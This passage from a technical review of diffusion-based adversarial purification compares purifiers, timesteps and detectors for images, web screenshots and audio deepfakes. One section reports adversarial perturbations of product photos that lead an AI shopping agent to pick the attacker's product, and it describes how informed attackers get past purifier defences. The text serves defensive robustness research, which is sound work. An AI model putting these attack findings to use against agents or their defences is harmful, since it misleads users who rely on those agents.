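The remedy depends on what $x_1$ shows. If it still shows a cat and the classifier labels it "dog", this is an ordinary mistake on a natural image, and only a better classifier can correct it. If the perturbation has turned a handwritten 5 into a 6, the classifier is right to output "6", and the test label should be changed to match. Someone has to look at the images to tell these cases apart, especially when the perturbations are large. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of up to 64/255 per colour value in product photos. They had two annotators sort 200 perturbed and 100 clean photos into classes, and the annotators were at least as accurate on the perturbed photos as on the clean ones.

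Park and colleagues want on-manifold changes to survive projection because their GOAR benchmark has to remove real information from images. In one test, they drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 64 dimensions, centred on $(1,\dots,1)$ and $(-1,\dots,-1)$, and shifted them along the direction that separates the clouds, mixed with varying amounts of random noise. The less noise the shift contained, the more errors the retrained classifier made, even though the procedure includes projection. Once a point is more than halfway to the other cloud, its nearest neighbours belong to the other class, so projection moves it further towards the wrong class.

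### Smooth perturbations

Park and colleagues concede that a diffusion model may project poorly when the off-manifold part of a shift has low-frequency components, which vary slowly across the image. They cite a 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues on transfer attacks, but do not test the weakness. The Gaussian model of denoising predicts this weakness. For example, a faint tint across half a photograph could just as well be a change in the lighting, so a denoiser mostly keeps it.

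Lin and colleagues measured how much of a smooth perturbation remains in a product photo after purification. Purifying at timestep 400, where the noise level is about 2.0, left a median of 62% of the perturbation's squared length. A milder four-step purifier called DC-4 left a median of 91%, which is about 95% of the perturbation's length.

Most of these attacks nevertheless failed. Without a defence, five smooth perturbations per page made an AI shopping agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages. With DC-4, the agent chose the right product on 87.5% of pages, even when the researchers counted only the most damaging of eight perturbations, smooth and otherwise. Halving the photo's resolution, compressing it as a JPEG and enlarging it again reduced the smooth attacks' successes from 41 pages to two, although this processing should leave a smooth pattern almost intact. The attacks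 therefore seem to depend on precise colour values, which even mild processing disturbs. Kassis and colleagues, however, computed their low-frequency perturbations through the purifier, and DiffPure failed almost completely. Perturbations that are both smooth and designed to survive the processing are the most dangerous.

Purifiers that estimate the required noise from the image also get it wrong when the perturbation is smooth. When Lin and colleagues added a smooth perturbation to the photo, SSNI's estimated timestep for the parts of the page containing it rose only from 78.5 to 79.3. The matched timestep for a perturbation that changes every colour value by 64/255 is about 145. A fixed timestep of 175 had the same clean accuracy as SSNI and a robust accuracy of 75.0%, compared with SSNI's 56.7%. The table shows other fixed timesteps, tested against attackers who did not know about the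 purifier.

| Timestep | 25 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on clean pages (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| Robust accuracy | 27.1% | 51.7% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 81.7% |

Adding noise helps until it starts to damage the photos themselves. With only 60 attacked pages, the decline after timestep 300 could be due to chance, but the loss on clean pages is clear.

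Some purifiers treat coarse and fine detail differently. MANI-Pure, for example, targets its noise at particular frequencies. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses blurring, which removes high frequencies, and needs no generative model. It first takes ten small steps that make the classifier's internal features for the image more similar to those for a blurred copy. It then takes 50 steps that push the original image's features further in that direction, with a penalty to keep clean images from changing too much. The table gives the results under AutoAttack with the usual ℓ∞ limits.

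| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 76.2% | 28.2% | 71.3% | 60.4% |
| First stage only | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Both stages | 91.8% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 67.1% |

These robust accuracies do not apply to an attacker who knows the defence. With only the first stage, the classifier did better on attacked images than on clean ones. This could not happen under an optimal adaptive attack, because the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. The method also limits its own changes to 1.25 times the attacker's limit, which a real defender would have to guess. It should be even weaker against a smooth perturbation, because the blurred copy contains nearly the same perturbation and gives little indication of where to move the image.

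### Web pages and text

A purifier moves its input towards the images its diffusion model was trained on. If that model has seen mostly photographs of objects, it may redraw small text as shapes that only resemble text. This matters for AI agents that read web pages from screenshots.

Lin and colleagues tested purifiers in front of an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. In one task, the agent answered TextVQA questions about photographs containing text. In the other, it had to find a requested product on a mock shop page of 960 × 540 pixels with five product photos. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet images of 256 × 256 pixels, so most of the purifiers worked on overlapping tiles of that size.

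Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise to the regions that the agent's vision network responds to most. Its original version takes 200 denoising steps, and DC-4 takes four. DiffCAP uses a network's internal representation of the image to decide when it has added enough noise. The table shows by how many percentage points each purifier lowered accuracy on clean inputs, and how long each took to purify a shop page on Nvidia H100 hardware.

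| Purifier | Loss on TextVQA | Loss on shop pages | Seconds per shop page |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4, image shrunk to 256 × 256 | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| DC, 200 steps | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
| DC-4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| SSNI | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Much of the 35.7-point loss probably comes from shrinking the image, which makes small text illegible whether or not a diffusion model processes it afterwards. Losses at full resolution better measure the purifier's effect. On 1,000 new TextVQA questions, DC-4 lowered the score by 5.9 points at full resolution and by 41.5 points when the images were shrunk first.

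On TextVQA, the 200-step version lost 11.4 points and the four-step DC-4 lost 4.0, but most of this gap comes from how Lin and colleagues scored them. They averaged the 200-step version's accuracy over four purifications, while for DC-4 they took the most common answer from 20. When they averaged DC-4's accuracy over four purifications too, it lost 10.8 points. Different draws of noise evidently spoil different answers, and a vote recovers many of them.

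Purifying less of the image does not avoid the loss. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, the loss was about the same as for the whole page. Purifying only the tiles with text had a similar effect on TextVQA, while purifying everything else caused almost no loss. Attacks depend on the same regions, so the purifier has to work on the parts of the image that the agent needs to read. With changes limited to 8/255, an attack on only the strokes of the letters succeeded on half of 50 images, while an attack on an equally large area without text succeeded on about 5% of 21 images.

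The shop pages show that purification can still be useful when the layout is unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues compared the purifiers with filters that need little computation, such as JPEG compression and added Gaussian noise. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, first without knowing the defence and then using gradients computed through it.

| Defence | Pages attacked | Defence unknown | Defence known |
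|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion model, fixed timestep 200 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

JPEG compression at quality 60 reduced clean accuracy as much as DC-4 did but gave far less protection, and most of that disappeared when the attacker knew about the compression. The version of DC-4 with more noise lost only 8.4 points to the informed attacker, but it reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for DC-4.

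The purifiers' accuracy figures may still be too high. The main attack ran for 60 iterations. When Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 and added a restart, accuracy on a sample of 20 pages fell by another 15 points with the fixed timestep, but by only 2.5 for DC-4.

Choosing where to add more noise contributed little to DC-4's robust accuracy. Against uninformed attackers, robust accuracy was 87.5% with this step and 84.2% without it, a difference within the margin of error. On a larger set of 273 pages, the difference was 1.6 points. The overall amount of noise mattered more than trying to locate the perturbation.

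### When the label depends on off-manifold detail

A diffusion model trained on the right kind of image can still remove information the classifier needs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that distinguish real photographs from images made by diffusion models. One, DIRE, runs a deterministic sampler backwards and then forwards, as Lorenz and colleagues did, and measures how much the reconstructed image differs from the original. Generated images usually have smaller reconstruction errors because they lie close to what the model can produce. Two other detectors, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, measure similar errors using a compressed representation of the image.

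For each of four generators, Jiang and colleagues attacked these detectors and then purified the images with the model that had produced the generated ones. Each test set contained 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, and purification started from timesteps equivalent to 10 to 100 out of 1,000. In most settings, accuracy stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the attack was computed through a reconstruction much like purification, so its perturbations survive purification. The second is that purification erases the small errors on which the detectors rely. Their test on unattacked images supports the second, since purification reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. The detectors would therefore have done poorly on attacked images even if purification had removed the whole perturbation.

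Some detectors distinguish generated images from real ones by how far an image lies from the generator's manifold. Projection sets this distance to zero for both kinds of image, so a more accurate projection would make these detectors worse.

### Purifying only suspicious inputs

Audio deepfake detectors have a similar problem, because they recognise synthetic speech by faint traces that a purifier may remove. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) trained the diffusion model on both genuine and synthetic speech, so that the distribution it learns includes the traces of synthesis. They also applied strong purification only to recordings that appeared to have been attacked.

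Their method converts a recording $v$ into a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, and purifies it lightly to get $\hat v$. If $s$ is the detector's score for genuine speech, the gap

$$d(v)=s(v)-s(\hat v)$$

should be near zero for an ordinary recording. For an attacked deepfake it should be large, because even light purification weakens the perturbation and the score falls. The method purifies the recording strongly if $d(v)$ exceeds $\mu+\gamma\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on unattacked recordings and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity. Otherwise, the detector receives the original recording.

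The next table adds the error rate on clean recordings to the average error rate under three attacks on the detector alone. Each is an equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the detector mistakes genuine speech for fake as often as it mistakes fake speech for genuine.

| Detector | No defence | DiffPure on every recording | Only flagged recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 53.8 | 12.6 | 5.6 |
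| RawGAT-ST | 24.0 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 50.9 | 29.7 | 21.7 |

The test flagged over 90% of the attacked recordings, and the error rate on clean ones stayed within one point of its value without a defence. Much of the improvement comes from choosing which recordings to purify strongly. When Kayhan and Yan applied the same strong purification to every recording, error rates were higher for clean recordings and under every attack.

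The advantage was smaller against an attacker who knew the whole procedure. On RawGAT-ST, the combined error was 14.2, compared with 18.3 for DiffPure. On AASIST it was 25.0, worse than the 20.0 achieved by rounding the audio signal to fewer levels. Both results are tentative because the attack was tested on only 120 fake recordings and used BPDA, whose approximate gradients have often made purifiers look more robust than they are.

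Selective purification also makes an informed attacker's task easier, because the perturbation only has to survive light purification. If the detector's score stays high after that step, the gap stays small and the recording never receives strong purification. The purifier changes only the strength of each frequency and reuses the phase (the timing of the waves) from the attacked recording, so any part of the perturbation in the phase remains.

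An equivalent test for images would compare the classifier's outputs before and after light purification. It might miss the smooth perturbations that fooled SSNI if light purification left both their shape and their effect intact. It would also help little with Jiang and colleagues' detectors, because purifying the flagged images would still remove the reconstruction errors that reveal their origin.

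### Running time

The 200-step version of DC took about 46 seconds to purify one shop page, while DC-4, the four-step version, took about one second. DC-4 was almost as robust against attackers who did not know the defence, with a robust accuracy of 83.2% on 273 new pages, compared with 85.0% for the 200-step version. Lin and colleagues ran the informed attack only on DC-4, so they do not show whether the longer process would resist it better. NADD takes about as long for an ImageNet picture.

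These times are for a single purification, but agents often need several. Lin and colleagues combined four purifications for each shop page. Running them one after another takes about three minutes with 200 steps and four seconds with DC-4. On TextVQA, one purification took 63.7 seconds with 200 steps and 1.4 seconds with DC-4. The vote over 20 purifications that limited DC-4's loss to 4.0 points would therefore take about 28 seconds per question.

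Working at full resolution also takes longer. DC-4 took 3.6 times as long on a shop page split into tiles as on the same page shrunk. SSNI took over 12 seconds for only two denoising steps, so it probably spent most of that time estimating the noise level.

Selective purification can reduce the average time, because most clean inputs need only the light treatment. An attacker could remove this saving by sending many inputs that trigger the strong treatment. Using fewer denoising steps saves time on every input, but it also reduces the computation needed for attacks with exact gradients by about the same factor.
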